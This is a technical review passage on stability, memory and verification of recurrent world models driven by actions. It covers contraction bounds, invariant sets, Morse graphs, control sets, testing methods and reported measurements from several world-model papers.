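The small loss in accuracy is not surprising, since simulations indicated that the effect of the tanks' starting levels also fades over time. The unconstrained network violated the condition by more than 3,000, but it may still contract. If the weights into the update gate have a row sum of 8, the bound on g_min alone can make the last term about 1,500 times ‖U_g‖, even if the gate never closes that far in practice. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) likewise calls the GRU conditions conservative,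 because they combine worst-case bounds on norms and slopes.

### Networks that contract by construction

A penalty only encourages stability, so one has to check the condition again after training. Some architectures, such as recurrent equilibrium networks, which solve an implicit equation at each step, are contracting for every choice of trainable parameters. *BoBDeLaN* uses this property so that its guarantee holds throughout training, whether or not the optimiser converges. Gokhale and colleagues use a similar parameterisation for image classifiers and report competitive accuracy, though that task doesn't test memory over time.

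Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, designed a contracting variant of the GRU. It has no update gate. Each step computes

h[t+1] = h[t] + s(−αh[t] + r ⊙ n),

where r is a gate, n is a tanh proposal, s is the step size and α pulls the state towards zero. The recurrent weight matrices for r and n are kept at norm 1 or less throughout training. The derivative of r ⊙ n with respect to h then has norm at most 1 + ¼ = 1.25.

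The experiments used α = 2.5 and s = 1/3. The paper's general condition on the step size is too strict to cover these values, but a direct calculation shows that the contraction factor of a single layer is at most (1 − 2.5/3) + 1.25/3 = 0.583. At three steps per second, less than 1% of a difference in the first layer's state remains after three seconds, whatever the inputs. For the second layer, which receives the first layer's state as input, Andrieu and colleagues use a weighted norm that counts differences in the first layer more heavily.

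They trained the network to correct a mobile robot's estimate of its own motion, using 18 hours of driving in four buildings. The network was more accurate than an ordinary GRU in a building that neither was trained on, and its results varied less across five training runs. Training took three to four times as long, which they attribute to less optimised code.

The ordinary GRU also learned to forget its starting state in all 20 trials. The researchers suggest that contraction may emerge in well-trained sequence models generally. This result is weak evidence for that, because the network only has to predict corrections from recent motion. A separate calculation adds up the corrected movements to obtain the robot's position. That running sum does not contract, since two different starting positions stay equally far apart when the same movements are added to both, so the system's longest-lasting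 memory is outside the contracting network.

### What a contracting model cannot remember

Contraction on the whole state space rules out any memory that needs more than one response to the same inputs. Suppose an agent either puts a key in a box or leaves the box empty, then closes it and walks away. If the later actions and observations are the same in both cases, the two hidden states converge. With a contraction factor of 0.583 per step, the difference between them after 50 steps is about 2 × 10⁻¹² of its original size. The prediction network would have to amplify that difference roughly 500 billion times to predict what the agent will see when it opens the box.

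A contraction factor μ close to 1 allows a much longer memory. At μ = 0.999, up to 37% of a difference in state can survive 1,000 steps, though the memory still fades. Slower forgetting also weakens the protection against disturbances, because the effect of input differences can accumulate to d/(1 − μ), which here is 1,000 times their single-step effect d.

Some tasks require a memory that never fades. Ceni and colleagues give the example of a network that adds incoming integers modulo N to a starting value. Different starting values must give different answers forever, under every input sequence, so the network needs N separate responses and cannot contract on its whole state space.

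The model can still contract within separate regions, one for each value it has to remember. An input may keep the state in its current region, as with the two strips, or move it to another. The proof only requires that the regions are convex, that the Jacobian bound holds in all of them, and that each input sends each region entirely into a single region. Two runs that start in the same region and receive the same inputs then always share a region and converge, while runs in different regions can remain apart. In the modular adder, adding 1 would send each region into the next.

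The tanh unit with w = 1.5 can store one bit in this way. The neutral actions are inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, and the two write actions are u = 3 and u = −3. Under neutral actions, a state that starts between −1 and −0.801 or between 0.801 and 1 stays in that interval. The action u = 3 sends every state to at least 0.905, and u = −3 sends every state to at most −0.905. Every action contracts within both intervals, and the unit holds its bit through any number of neutral actions until a write action replaces it.

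The guarantee holds only if the state starts in one of the two intervals. Andrieu and colleagues follow the common practice of resetting their ordinary GRU's state to zero at the start of each training sequence. In the tanh unit, zero lies between the intervals, so even small variations in the neutral input before the first write action can determine which bit the unit stores.

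## Covering all admissible sequences with invariant sets, graphs and tests

With 18 actions there are 18¹⁵, or about 6.7 × 10¹⁸, possible sequences of 15 steps. At a billion rollouts per second, running them all from one starting state would take more than 200 years. A contraction bound covers them all, but only where differences between the model's states shrink over time. For a model that must retain information, one can instead track whole sets of states without recording which sequence led to which state.

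### Following every reachable state at once

For a set M of hidden states, let F(M) contain every next state that some admissible input can produce from some state in M:

F(M) = { f(x, u) : x in M, u admissible }.

Applying the set-valued map F 15 times to a starting state gives all the states that 15-step sequences can reach. This takes 15 set updates instead of 18¹⁵ runs, but the sets can have complicated shapes that make them hard to store.

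*Topological bifurcations of minimal invariant sets for set-valued dynamical systems* (Lamb, Rasmussen and Rodrigues, 2011) studies minimal invariant sets, which are closed and bounded sets M with F(M) = M that contain no smaller such set. No admissible sequence can drive the state out of a minimal invariant set. These sets are the natural candidates for attractors of F, but not all of them attract. For example, if only one input is admissible, an unstable fixed point is also a minimal invariant set. At least one minimal invariant set exists when the state space is closed and bounded and F is continuous, and no two overlap.

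For the tanh unit with recurrent weight w = 1.5, we can find the invariant intervals by hand. If the inputs range from −U to U, then F sends the interval from a to b to the interval from tanh(1.5a − U) to tanh(1.5b + U). The interval stays the same if a is the upper fixed point under u = −U and b is the upper fixed point under u = U. With U = 0.15, this gives the interval from 0.753 to 0.907. A state that starts in this interval stays in it under every input sequence, and the same is true of its mirror image. The slope in both intervals is at most 0.65, so by the contraction theorem each sequence has exactly one response in each interval.

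| Input bound U | Minimal invariant sets | Starting states that can go either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.801 to 0.894, and its mirror image | −0.206 to 0.206 |
| 0.15 | 0.753 to 0.907, and its mirror image | −0.324 to 0.324 |
| 0.2 | 0.649 to 0.918, and its mirror image | −0.496 to 0.496 |
| 0.2075 | 0.577 to 0.920, and its mirror image | −0.577 to 0.577 |
| 0.21 | −0.920 to 0.920 | none, because there is only one set |
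| 0.3 | −0.936 to 0.936 | none, because there is only one set |

The two sets stay more than 1.15 apart until U passes the fold threshold of 0.2075, when a single set replaces them and immediately fills the gap. Lamb and colleagues prove that this sudden change is typical. If the inputs can always push the next state a little in every direction, two minimal invariant sets can't approach each other gradually until they touch. A set can grow or shrink gradually as a parameter changes, as the table shows for U up to 0.2075, but at a bifurcation it suddenly changes size, appears or vanishes. At that point, the set must touch its dual, which here consists of the states that don't reliably end up in the set. In the table, the set and its dual meet at 0.577.

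The threshold is also a safety margin, equal to 0.2075 for the stored bit in the tanh unit. Lamb, Rasmussen and Tey (2025), in *Bifurcations of the Hénon map with additive bounded noise*, cite proposals to measure a system's resilience by the largest disturbance that never drives it out of an attractor's basin. They note that the invariant sets bifurcate at this disturbance size.

A jump in the invariant set may not show up in a short rollout. With U = 0.21, the only invariant set runs from −0.920 to 0.920, but a unit that starts at 0.859 can't get below 0.623 in 15 steps, because it moves slowly near the ghost of the lost fixed point. For a claim about 15-step rollouts, applying F 15 times gives a much tighter bound than the invariant set.

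A single invariant set can also contain more than one stable response to the same input sequence. With U = 0.3 there is one invariant set, but an input held at zero has two stable responses inside it, at 0.859 and −0.859. An input alternating between 0.3 and −0.3 also has two. A single set means that some sequence can carry the state from one side to the other. Two separate invariant sets do guarantee that every admissible sequence has at least one response in each, so no admissible sequence can merge them.

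With a finite set of actions, F sends each state to a few separate points, so the inputs can't push the state in every direction and the theorem about sudden jumps doesn't apply. Adding a small ball around each point restores the theorem's condition, but the analysis then also covers disturbances that the actions can't cause.

### When two runs are enough

The calculation for the tanh unit needed only the two extreme inputs because the update preserves order, meaning that if x ≤ y and u ≤ v, then f(x, u) ≤ f(y, v). If a network has this property entry by entry, a run that starts from the lowest state and always receives the lowest input stays below every other run, and a run that starts from the highest state and always receives the highest input stays above every other run. These two runs therefore bound the states reached under all 6.7 × 10¹⁸ sequences.

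A network of the form tanh(Wx + Bu) preserves order if W and B have no negative entries. Reversing the signs of some units and inputs can sometimes make a network with negative weights order-preserving too, but only if every loop of recurrent connections contains an even number of negative weights. In a fully connected network of N units with random signs, the chance of this is 2^(N−1−N²), which is one in eight for two units and about 4 × 10⁻²⁸ for ten. Training doesn't favour such patterns unless they improve performance on the task.

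Gates cause a further problem when they depend on the action or on other units, because the same change in those inputs can raise a unit's next state in one situation and lower it in another. In a GRU, opening the update gate raises a unit's state if it is below its proposal and lowers it if it is above.

Discrete actions also often can't be ranked. The two-unit network that remembers a sign only while its actions alternate has no negative recurrent weights, so it preserves order. But its inputs are (0, −10) and (−10, 0), and neither is lower in both entries. The bounding runs therefore have to use (−10, −10) and (0, 0), which no action produces. They show only that both units end up between −1 and 0.958, and this range gives no information about the memory.

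One can still bound the states of any network by tracking a lower and an upper limit for each unit and taking the worst combination at every step. The limits stay valid but may grow even when the states shrink. Suppose a linear map rotates a two-unit state by 45° and shortens it by 20%. Every state goes to zero, but the sides of the box formed by the limits grow by 13% per step, because each update tilts the box and the new limits form a larger upright box around it.

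### Turning the dynamics into a finite graph

If order doesn't help, one can divide the state space into small cells and record which cells can lead to which. Arai, Kalies and colleagues, in *A Database Schema for the Analysis of Global Dynamics of Multiparameter Systems*, automated this for systems with unknown parameters. With the action in place of their parameters, the method works like this:

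1. Divide a region that the state never leaves into cells.
2. For each cell, compute a box that contains f(x, u) for every state x in the cell and every admissible input u. Interval arithmetic does this by putting whole ranges into the formula for f and rounding outwards.
3. Draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that the box touches.
4. Group the cells into strongly connected components, in which a path leads from every cell to every other, and keep those that contain at least one arrow.
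5. Draw the kept components as nodes, with arrows showing which can lead to which. This is the Morse graph.

All behaviour that can continue or recur forever lies in one of the nodes, and the state only passes through everywhere else. A node with no arrows to other nodes marks a region that traps the state. *Morse Graphs* (2022) applies the method to robot controllers and states the guarantee that matters for safety, which is that no trajectory from a cell ever enters a node's region if the graph has no path from that cell to the node.

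Arai and colleagues assume that the parameters are unknown but constant. However, their boxes cover every parameter value in a range, and the arrows aren't labelled with the value that produced them. The graph therefore includes paths on which the value changes at every step, so the guarantee about unreachable regions also holds for arbitrary action sequences. Their results about periodic orbits inside a node hold only for constant parameters.

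The tanh unit with U = 0.15 needs only ten cells of width 0.2. The top two cells, which cover 0.6 to 1, lead only to each other and themselves, so they form a trap. The bottom two cells form another. The four cells between −0.4 and 0.4 form a node with paths to both traps. Because no path leaves a trap, no admissible sequence can move the state from one trap to the other.

The graph also contains two false nodes. The cell from 0.4 to 0.6 has an arrow to itself because some states in it remain there for one step. But every input in the range pushes these states upwards, so none can stay there indefinitely. With cells of width 0.02, no node remains between 0.4 and 0.6.

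Overestimates can also merge separate invariant sets. With U = 0.2 the unit still has two invariant sets, but a graph of six equal cells has a single node covering everything. The top cell starts at 0.667, and its lowest image is 0.664, just inside the next cell down. To separate the sets, a cell boundary has to lie between 0.496 and 0.649. This interval shrinks to nothing as U approaches 0.2075, so the grid has to become finer as U nears that threshold.

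False nodes of the first kind appeared in the population model that Arai and colleagues used as a test. For one range of parameters, the graph had seven nodes, three of which contained only 4, 8 and 11 cells. All three disappeared after their cells were divided once more. *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example of a node that contains no recurrent states.

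In a version of the same population model, the number of traps found depended on the range of inputs. Kalies, Mischaikow and Vandervorst (2026), in *A Homological Approach to Dynamics*, used 2²³ cells, about 8.4 million. When both parameters were fixed at 23.15, the graph had two traps. When each could take any value from 23.15 to 23.45, it had only one. This result doesn't show whether the wider range contains values that really join the traps or the larger boxes created false arrows.

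The slack in the boxes is also useful. Kalies and colleagues point out that a graph remains valid for every function whose values lie inside the boxes, however complicated the function is. Unlike a list of fixed points, a world model's certificate could therefore remain valid through further training, as long as the new update map stays within the old boxes.

### The cost of many dimensions

Halving each of n dimensions d times gives 2^(nd) cells. Arai and colleagues halved each of two dimensions 12 times, which would give 16.8 million cells, but they refined only the cells that could still contain recurrent behaviour. The seven nodes together had about 111,000 cells. This selective refinement helps only if the recurrent part is small. A network of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, cells even if each unit's range is halved only once.

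Lamb, Rasmussen and Tey say the cell approach takes a lot of computation even in the plane. They instead track only the boundary of the invariant set, using a map that updates each boundary point together with its outward direction. This map is an ordinary dynamical system, so its fixed points and their eigenvalues can be used to detect when the set is about to jump. But the method requires an invertible update and disturbances that fill a ball around the next state, and neither condition is likely to hold for a GRU with discrete actions.

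Another way to reduce the computation is to learn a few coordinates and build the graph in them. *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) compressed the 67-dimensional state of a simulated humanoid robot into two dimensions. The graph had one attractor for the desired behaviour, one for failure, and a region between them from which the robot could end up in either. The controller was a fixed policy, so the graph covers only the actions this policy chooses. Covering all actions would require arrows from each cell for every action.

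*MORALS* and *V-MORALS* (2026), its version for visual input, also compute arrows by running the learned dynamics from the corners of each cell. This takes little compute, but interior points can map outside the region that the corner images suggest. Unless a bound on the slope of f accounts for these points, the graph may lack arrows for transitions that can occur, so a missing path doesn't prove that the system can't get from one cell to another.

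Compression adds its own error. *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (Bailon, Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which a trap in the learned coordinates corresponds to a trap in the original system. Suppose the learned dynamics send a region N into its own interior, leaving a margin τ to the edge. The original states that encode into N also form a trap if, for every such state, encoding it and then applying the learned dynamics gives a result less than τ away from applying the true dynamics and then encoding. For a world model, this condition would have to hold under every admissible action.

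Bailon and colleagues say that checking the condition is usually impossible or intractable, and samples violated it in several of their examples. In a three-dimensional population model, the learned dynamics had a third attractor, but there was no evidence of it in the original system. The estimated errors were much larger than the grid cells, and a coarser grid removed the extra attractor. A grid finer than the model's error can therefore add detail that exists only in the learned coordinates.

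They also tested whether the graph could predict which of two stable patterns a 64-dimensional simulation would reach. On average, it was wrong for 0.6% of starting states with one learned coordinate and for 0.07% with three. But it left the outcome undetermined for 57% of starting states with one coordinate and 40% with three. These systems had no inputs. Adding actions would enlarge every cell's image, so the undetermined share would probably rise.

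### What a controller can do inside each node

Control theorists arrive at the same sets by asking where a controller can steer the state. In the theory of Colonius and Kliemann, a control set is a largest possible region in which suitable inputs can bring any state arbitrarily close to any other. *Control Sets for Affine Systems, Spectral Properties and Projective Spaces* (2022) sets out their distinction between invariant control sets, which the state cannot leave under any input, and variant ones, which it can. Lamb, Rasmussen and Rodrigues note that the minimal invariant sets of a control system are exactly its invariant control sets.

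The tanh unit with U = 0.15 has both invariant and variant control sets. The two trapping intervals are invariant control sets. The states between −0.324 and 0.324 form a variant one. An agent can move the state anywhere within this band or push it out on either side, but can't bring it back, even though every held action from −0.15 to 0.15 has both stable fixed points.

A cell graph can't follow the state exactly, since moving between cells allows a small error at every step. The matching concept is a chain control set. *The chain control set of discrete-time linear systems* (2023) describes it for systems that update in steps, allowing small jumps between pieces of a trajectory when connecting two states. As the cells and overestimates shrink, the graph's nodes approach these sets. In continuous time, *Chain controllability of linear control systems* (2023) relates chain control sets to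 the recurrent sets of a larger system whose state includes the whole input sequence.

In this larger system, two responses to the same input sequence are separate points. The set of states contains only their positions, so one set can hold several responses. *Uniformly hyperbolic control theory* (2015) gives conditions, again in continuous time, under which a chain control set holds exactly one response for each input. Roughly, each direction must be uniformly stretched or uniformly shrunk. The middle band of the tanh unit is a simple counterpart in discrete time. Every update there stretches distances by at least 2.6%, so for each input sequence exactly one trajectory stays in the band forever.

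### Adding rules about the sequence

So far, any admissible input could follow any other. *Interpreting multi-stable behaviour in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, 2021) suggests requiring the echo state property only for a chosen family of sequences. Such a family can be defined by a rule that limits which inputs may follow each input.

An automaton can enforce such a rule by keeping track of what may come next. In Ashwin and Ceni's example, every run of 0s lasts at least three steps and every run of 1s lasts four to six. Storing the last seven symbols would take up to 128 states, but an automaton that only counts the current run needs nine. It counts 0s up to three, staying at three if more follow, and 1s up to six.

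Combining the rule with the cell graph gives a graph whose nodes are pairs (cell, automaton state). An arrow runs from one pair to another exactly when some input that the rule allows moves the automaton from the first state to the second and can move the hidden state from the first cell to the second. Every admissible sequence then corresponds to a path, and the components and traps can be found as before. This multiplies the number of nodes by at most the number of automaton states, so ten cells and nine states give up to 90 pairs. Adding a dimension and halving it 12 times would instead multiply the number of cells by 4,096.

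For the tanh unit with inputs of 0.3 and −0.3, suppose no input may occur more than four times in a row. Without this rule, the graph must connect the upper and lower sides, because −0.3 can repeat until the state crosses zero. The update preserves order, so the worst case for the upper side under the rule is a repeating cycle of four negative inputs and one positive. The lowest trapped states after the first, second, third and fourth negative inputs are 0.711, 0.645, 0.583 and 0.519. The positive input then raises the state to at least 0.792. The upper and lower sides therefore remain separate under every sequence that obeys the rule.

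A limit of five no longer separates them. If five negative inputs and one positive input are repeated in a cycle, a unit that starts at 0.859 falls below zero, but only after 40 steps, so a 15-step test of this pattern would not show the switch.

An automaton can also record history without forbidding any action sequences. In the one-bit memory from the previous section, the write actions can always change the bit, so there is only one minimal invariant set, in two pieces. Pairing the hidden state with a two-state automaton that records the last write separates these pieces. The hidden state is always in the upper piece when the last write was positive and in the lower piece when it was negative. This proves that the memory is correct after any sequence that begins with a write, which the invariant set alone doesn't show.

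A graph that allows an action to repeat any number of times also allows it to repeat forever, so it can't express the rule that every action eventually stops. If a policy chooses actions from the hidden state, that rule doesn't fit in the graph either, so each cell instead keeps only the arrows for actions that the policy could choose there. This removes no arrows if the policy gives every action some probability, as DreamerV3's does.

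### Tests and what they miss

A model that is too large for a reliable graph can still be tested. Tests can find real failures that a loose bound can't distinguish from false ones, but each testing method leaves different sequences untried.

**Random sequences** give a statistical guarantee. If a million independent rollouts contain no failure, we can be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below about three in a million. But this holds only for the distribution that produced the rollouts. With 18 equally likely actions and 15 steps, up to about 2 × 10¹³ sequences could still fail, and a planner that searches for high predicted reward may favor them.

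Random sequences should also obey the same rules as the real ones. Ashwin and Ceni do this by giving each arrow in their automaton a probability, so that a random walk through it produces only admissible sequences. The probabilities determine which long runs the test is likely to include.

**Covering all short words** is more systematic. In a million random 15-step rollouts with 18 actions, about 99.7% of all five-action words occur, but only about 25% of six-action words do. A de Bruijn sequence, which contains every word of a given length once, needs about 105,000 steps for length four and 1.9 million for length five. However, each word then starts from only one hidden state, so in a model that stores a bit, a harmful word may occur only while the bit has the value that makes the word harmless. Word coverage also misses slow effects. In the unit with a limit of five repeats, no admissible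 word of six inputs lowers the state from 0.859 to below 0.49, but the 40-step pattern above switches the unit.

**Coverage-guided tests** keep any sequence that brings the hidden state to a new region, then vary that sequence to find more regions. They handle memory better because the search can continue from unusual states. The result depends on the definition of a region. In the two-bit network described earlier, pulses switched the memory by pushing the state out of the plane where it spent most of its time. A test that measured coverage only within that plane could reach full coverage and miss the switch.

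**Searching for the worst actions** means scoring an action sequence, for example by its distance to an unsafe region, and changing the sequence to worsen the score. For continuous actions, the search can follow the score's gradient, but this almost disappears where tanh units are saturated. For discrete actions, it can explore a tree of possible sequences, but it has to discard most branches early.

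In the two-variable unit used to illustrate rate-induced tipping, a search that lowers x as much as possible at each step misses a successful attack. The second variable, s, slowly tracks the input u, and the first variable, x, responds to u − s. Suppose x starts at 0.859, s starts at zero, and u can range from −0.3 to 0.3. The search chooses u = −0.3 every time, so x falls to about 0.65 and then recovers as s catches up. The successful attack first holds u at 0.3, which raises x for a while, so a search with too short a horizon would discard it at the first step. Once s has caught up, the attack switches u to −0.3, and this sudden drop of 0.6 sends x to the lower attractor.

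Graphs and tests work best together. If each arrow also lists the actions that could have produced it, a path from a safe cell to an unsafe one gives a candidate action sequence to test. If the real model reaches the unsafe region under that sequence, the failure is real. Otherwise, the point where the model's trajectory leaves the path shows which cells to divide further. Repeating this can end with a real failure or a proof of safety, though in a high-dimensional model the computing budget may run out first.

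## What has been measured in action-driven world models

Measurements on trained world models mostly record how far rollouts move apart or together under sampled actions, and how well the rollouts agree with the real environment. This is less than a complete map of a recurrent world model, which would list its attractors and basins under every action and show how they combine when the actions change.

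### How far rollouts separate in 20 steps

*Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (Bhand and Joshi, 2026) studied how a common training loss affects the spread of rollouts. The model updates a latent state z with a GRU-based network, and each update moves every entry of z by at most 0.5. The loss, weighted by λ, penalises the difference between the state predicted up to 20 steps ahead and the state the encoder computes from the actual frame.

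The expansion measure, L₂₀, is based on 240 random pairs of encoded states, each rolled forward for 20 steps. In models with actions, both members of a pair received the same action sequence. L₂₀ is the 95th percentile of the ratio of a pair's final distance to its initial distance, so a value below 1 means that about 95% or more of the sampled pairs ended closer together than they started.

| Data | Actions | L₂₀ without the loss | L₂₀ at λ = 0.8 |
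|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-MNIST (drifting digits) | no | 4.96 | 1.01 |
| KTH (videos of people moving) | no | 3.32 | 1.41 |
| Pendulum | yes | 2.51 | 1.74 |
| CartPole | yes | 2.96 | 3.17 |

On the drifting digits, the loss also halved the prediction error at 20 steps. Four of six training runs on that dataset ended below 1, but none on the other three datasets did. For one trained Pendulum model, the choice among random, zero and matched actions made little difference, with values between 1.73 and 1.85.

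Bhand and Joshi suggest that actions make contraction harder because the latent state has to preserve the directions that matter for control. But the KTH model didn't fall below 1 either, and it receives no actions, so actions can't be the whole explanation. Bhand and Joshi also added noise to the digit model's state during training and found that L₂₀ rose roughly as 1.23 + 1.82η, where η is the noise level. They then assigned each control task an effective noise level. For CartPole, the formula gives about 3.1, close to the measured value. For Pendulum, it gives 2.2, well above the measured 1.74.

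An accurate model can have a value above 1. In the simulated pendulum, a small tilt from upright grows more than twentyfold in 20 steps without torque, and the model has to reproduce that growth. The digit model has no input, so if its update contracted everywhere, its predictions for every video would eventually and wrongly settle on the same still image.

Contraction didn't help with planning either. When a simple planner used the Pendulum models, the average return (higher is better) was −713 without the loss, −756 at λ = 0.8 and −768 at λ = 1.2. Each average comes from only three training runs, and the return without the loss varied by 62 between runs, so this is weak evidence that the loss does harm.

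### What a 95th percentile leaves out

Bhand and Joshi state that L₂₀ is not a certificate of contraction. One reason is that 12 of the 240 pairs can separate by any amount without affecting the 95th percentile. The choice of action sequences is a more serious problem. With the earlier matrices A and B, the two 20-step sequences that alternate throughout make differences grow, and all the others erase them. About one in 2,200 tests with 240 random sequences would include one of these two, and even then L₂₀ would be zero.

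A ratio below 1 also doesn't show that two states will merge. Starting from 0.9 and −0.9, the tanh unit with recurrent weight 1.5 and no input converges to 0.859 and −0.859, respectively. The distance between the two states shrinks by 5% but never reaches zero. The contraction theorem avoids these gaps because it covers every pair of states in a region and every admissible action.

### Contraction relative to the real motion

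In *LeHami*, Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) compared the distance between rollouts with the distance between the encoded true states at the same time. A ratio of 1 means the model separates states as much as the environment does. They kept the encoder fixed and compared two ordinary predictors, a feedforward network and a transformer, with their own design, LeHami. They trained all three on eight-step rollouts.

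| Environment | Steps | Feedforward | Transformer | LeHami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, no torque | 30 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| Pendulum, random torque | 30 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Mass on a spring | 50 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| Two-body system | 70 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.50 |

Both ordinary predictors contract the rollouts. Yalovetzky and colleagues point out that training on short sequences hardly penalises this. Shrinking distances by 1% per step leaves 92% of the original distance after eight steps, but only about 60% after 50. Noise adds to the contraction because the prediction with the lowest squared error is an average over possible futures, and that average can be the same for different states.

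The pendulum results are consistent with those of Bhand and Joshi, who found expansion. If rollouts separate by a factor of 1.7 while the real states separate by a factor of 2, the model expands relative to the starting distance but contracts relative to the real states. The comparison with the real states is more useful for judging a world model. However, only the pendulum with torque tests the effect of actions, since the fifth environment, a cart pole, also ran without force.

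### A latent state that cannot contract

LeHami prevents contraction through the form of its update. Its state has two halves, q and p, where the encoder supplies q and p estimates how fast q is changing. Two learned functions, T(p) and V(q, u), determine the motion, and the action u enters only through V. With ∇ for the gradient and s for the step size, and leaving out a constant rescaling, one update is

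p½ = p[t] − (s/2) ∇V(q[t], u[t])

q[t+1] = q[t] + s ∇T(p½)

p[t+1] = p½ − (s/2) ∇V(q[t+1], u[t]).

Each line shifts one half of the state by an amount that depends only on the other half and the action. This shift can shear a region of states but can't change its volume. So no fixed point can attract a whole neighbourhood, because the neighbourhood would have to shrink into ever smaller regions, which is impossible at constant volume. Each line is also reversible, so two different states can never merge.

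These guarantees still hold when the agent switches between actions. If every step preserves volume, any sequence of steps does too. A mixed sequence therefore cannot have an attracting response, and the echo index is undefined. Because every step is reversible, every state has its own infinite past, so the echo state property fails under every sequence.

Fixed points can still exist. When the action u is held constant, they are exactly the states where ∇V(q, u) and ∇T(p) are both zero. An analyst can therefore search for q and p separately, and repeat only the search for q when the action changes. Two fixed points can merge and disappear as the action changes, but neither is an attractor.

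The design does not keep rollouts bounded when actions switch. Take T = ½p² and V = ½kq² with a step size of 1, and let the action choose k = 0.268 or k = 2. Under either action alone, the state circles the origin and stays within a fixed distance of it. But three steps with the first action followed by one step with the second halve the size of q and double the size of p. Repeating this cycle makes p grow without limit, while the volume stays the same.

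After 30 steps with torque, LeHami's error in the pendulum's angle was 0.60 radians, compared with 0.81 for the feedforward network and 0.71 for the transformer. After ten steps, both of those models were more accurate than LeHami. LeHami also reached fewer planning goals than LeWorldModel, a transformer-based latent model with its own encoder.

Yalovetzky and colleagues note that strong friction contracts the real system's state-space volume, which LeHami cannot reproduce. For example, a pendulum with friction comes to rest at the bottom, so its world model should have an attractor there. LeHami has a similar difficulty with events that erase information, because it can't merge two histories that lead to the same state.

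### A spectral limit on part of the update

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Dreamer*, allow contraction but control its strength. They replace the deterministic GRU in a Dreamer-style recurrent state-space model with the update

φ[t+1] = clip(Kφ[t] + B₁a[t] + H(φ[t], a[t]) + B₂z[t]),

where φ is the deterministic state, a the action and z comes from the sampled latent. The function clip is a scaled tanh with a slope of at most 1. The matrix K consists of 2 × 2 blocks, each of which rotates two entries of the state and multiplies their length by a learned radius. The design keeps every radius within chosen limits, such as 0.75 and 0.95.

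The limit on K covers only the motion without actions. The term B₁a adds the same vector to two runs that share an action, so it can't separate them. But H multiplies features of the state by features of the action, so the action changes how quickly two states separate. Li and colleagues say that the limit on K does not prove that the whole controlled system is stable.

The paper proves a bound on the whole update. If two runs share the same actions and the same z, each step multiplies their distance by at most κ = ρ + L, where ρ is the largest radius in K and L bounds how strongly H responds to the state. If κ is below 1 for all allowed actions, the update is guaranteed to contract however the actions switch. The drone-navigation model has ρ = 0.881, so this guarantee requires L to be below 0.119, but the paper doesn't report L.

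Anyone with the trained weights could check this more precisely. For a given action, H is linear in φ, so the Jacobian before clipping is K + M(a), where M(a) depends linearly on the action. Its norm is largest at a corner of the box of allowed actions. The drone's action has three components between −1 and 1, so checking the norm at the box's eight corners would cover all possible actions. If all eight norms are below 1, any two runs with the same actions and latents converge, whatever the action sequence.

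In the navigation test, the model reached the target in 73.8% of 240 flights, compared with 53.8% for DreamerV3. Removing the spectral limit barely changed the success rate in a smaller test (72.5% without it, 71.2% with it), but the latent prediction error after 64 steps rose from 0.023 to 0.389. Removing H, the term that the spectral limit does not cover, cut the success rate to 8.8%, so the controller depends most on H.

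Li and colleagues also trained six versions with different upper limits on the radii. The version with the smallest ρ, 0.849, had the lowest latent error, but predictions of the distance sensor and velocity were best at ρ = 0.881, and predictions of reward and the direction to the target were best at 0.943. At 1.026 the latent error was more than 40 times as large as at 0.943. Strong contraction makes latent states easier to predict partly because it removes the differences between them. With ρ = 0.881, even the most persistent pattern in K keeps only 15% of its size after 15 steps and 0.03% after 64, so any longer memory has to involve H or the sampled latent.

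### Rollouts trapped in one place

In *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran models of fixed 3D mazes for 10,000 frames under random actions. Their baseline was a diffusion model, which generates each frame's latent by removing noise in stages, so it is not a recurrent network of the kind discussed so far. The baseline got trapped in repeating loops and could show a wall of one colour for thousands of frames.

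Xia and colleagues trace the model's prediction errors to the autoencoder, which compresses each image into a latent vector. Because the autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct images, it places similar-looking walls close together even if they are far apart in the maze. The predictor then jumps between these places instead of following the corridors. Xia and colleagues call the resulting regions "attractor states". When they gave a model with the same architecture the true position and heading instead of learned latents, its error stayed near zero in their 63-step tests. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the latent space causes much of the error.

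Calling the trapped regions attractors in the strict sense is an interpretation. The actions kept changing, so a trap can't just be the fixed point of one held action. It could be an invariant set, or only a region that random actions rarely leave, like one side of zero for the weakly driven tanh unit. For example, escaping might require walking forward for a long time, which random actions seldom do. A search for an action sequence that escapes could distinguish the two cases. The published evidence is mainly images from the rollouts, and it doesn't include a measurement of whether trapped rollouts merge.

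Adding a loss that keeps nearby moments of a trajectory together and spreads different trajectories apart largely removed the problem. In the larger maze, the loss reduced the error of a network that estimated position and heading using the latent state, from 0.106 to 0.058. The 10,000-frame rollout also moved through different parts of the maze.

### Rollouts that barely depend on the actions

The opposite failure is a rollout that keeps moving plausibly but is unaffected by the actions. In *ActSWM*, Gan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) called this context collapse and tested for it in *Minecraft*. They gave a model 32 past frames, then rolled it forward for 32 steps, once with the recorded actions and once with all actions set to zero. They compared both rollouts with the latent states of the real future using cosine similarity, which equals 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

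Near the end of the rollout, LeWorldModel with multi-step training had a similarity of 0.972 under the recorded actions and 0.970 under zero actions. It could apparently predict the rest of the video from the past frames alone. LeWorldModel is a transformer, but a recurrent model could fail in the same way, because its hidden state also summarises the past.

Gan and colleagues do not describe this in terms of attractors, but a model that barely responds to its actions has nearly the same held-input map for every action. Its fixed points hardly move as the action changes, and switching actions hardly affects the state. This differs from contraction, in which the effect of the starting state fades but the model may still respond strongly to its inputs. A claim about all action sequences is easy to prove for a model that barely responds to them, but the proof does not help predict what those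 actions do in the game.

ActSWM adds two losses. One penalises a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the rollout under recorded actions and the rollout under zero actions. The other penalises errors when a fixed, randomly initialised network predicts each action from the change in latent state. With these losses, the rollout's similarity to the real future was 0.923 under recorded actions and 0.163 under zero actions.

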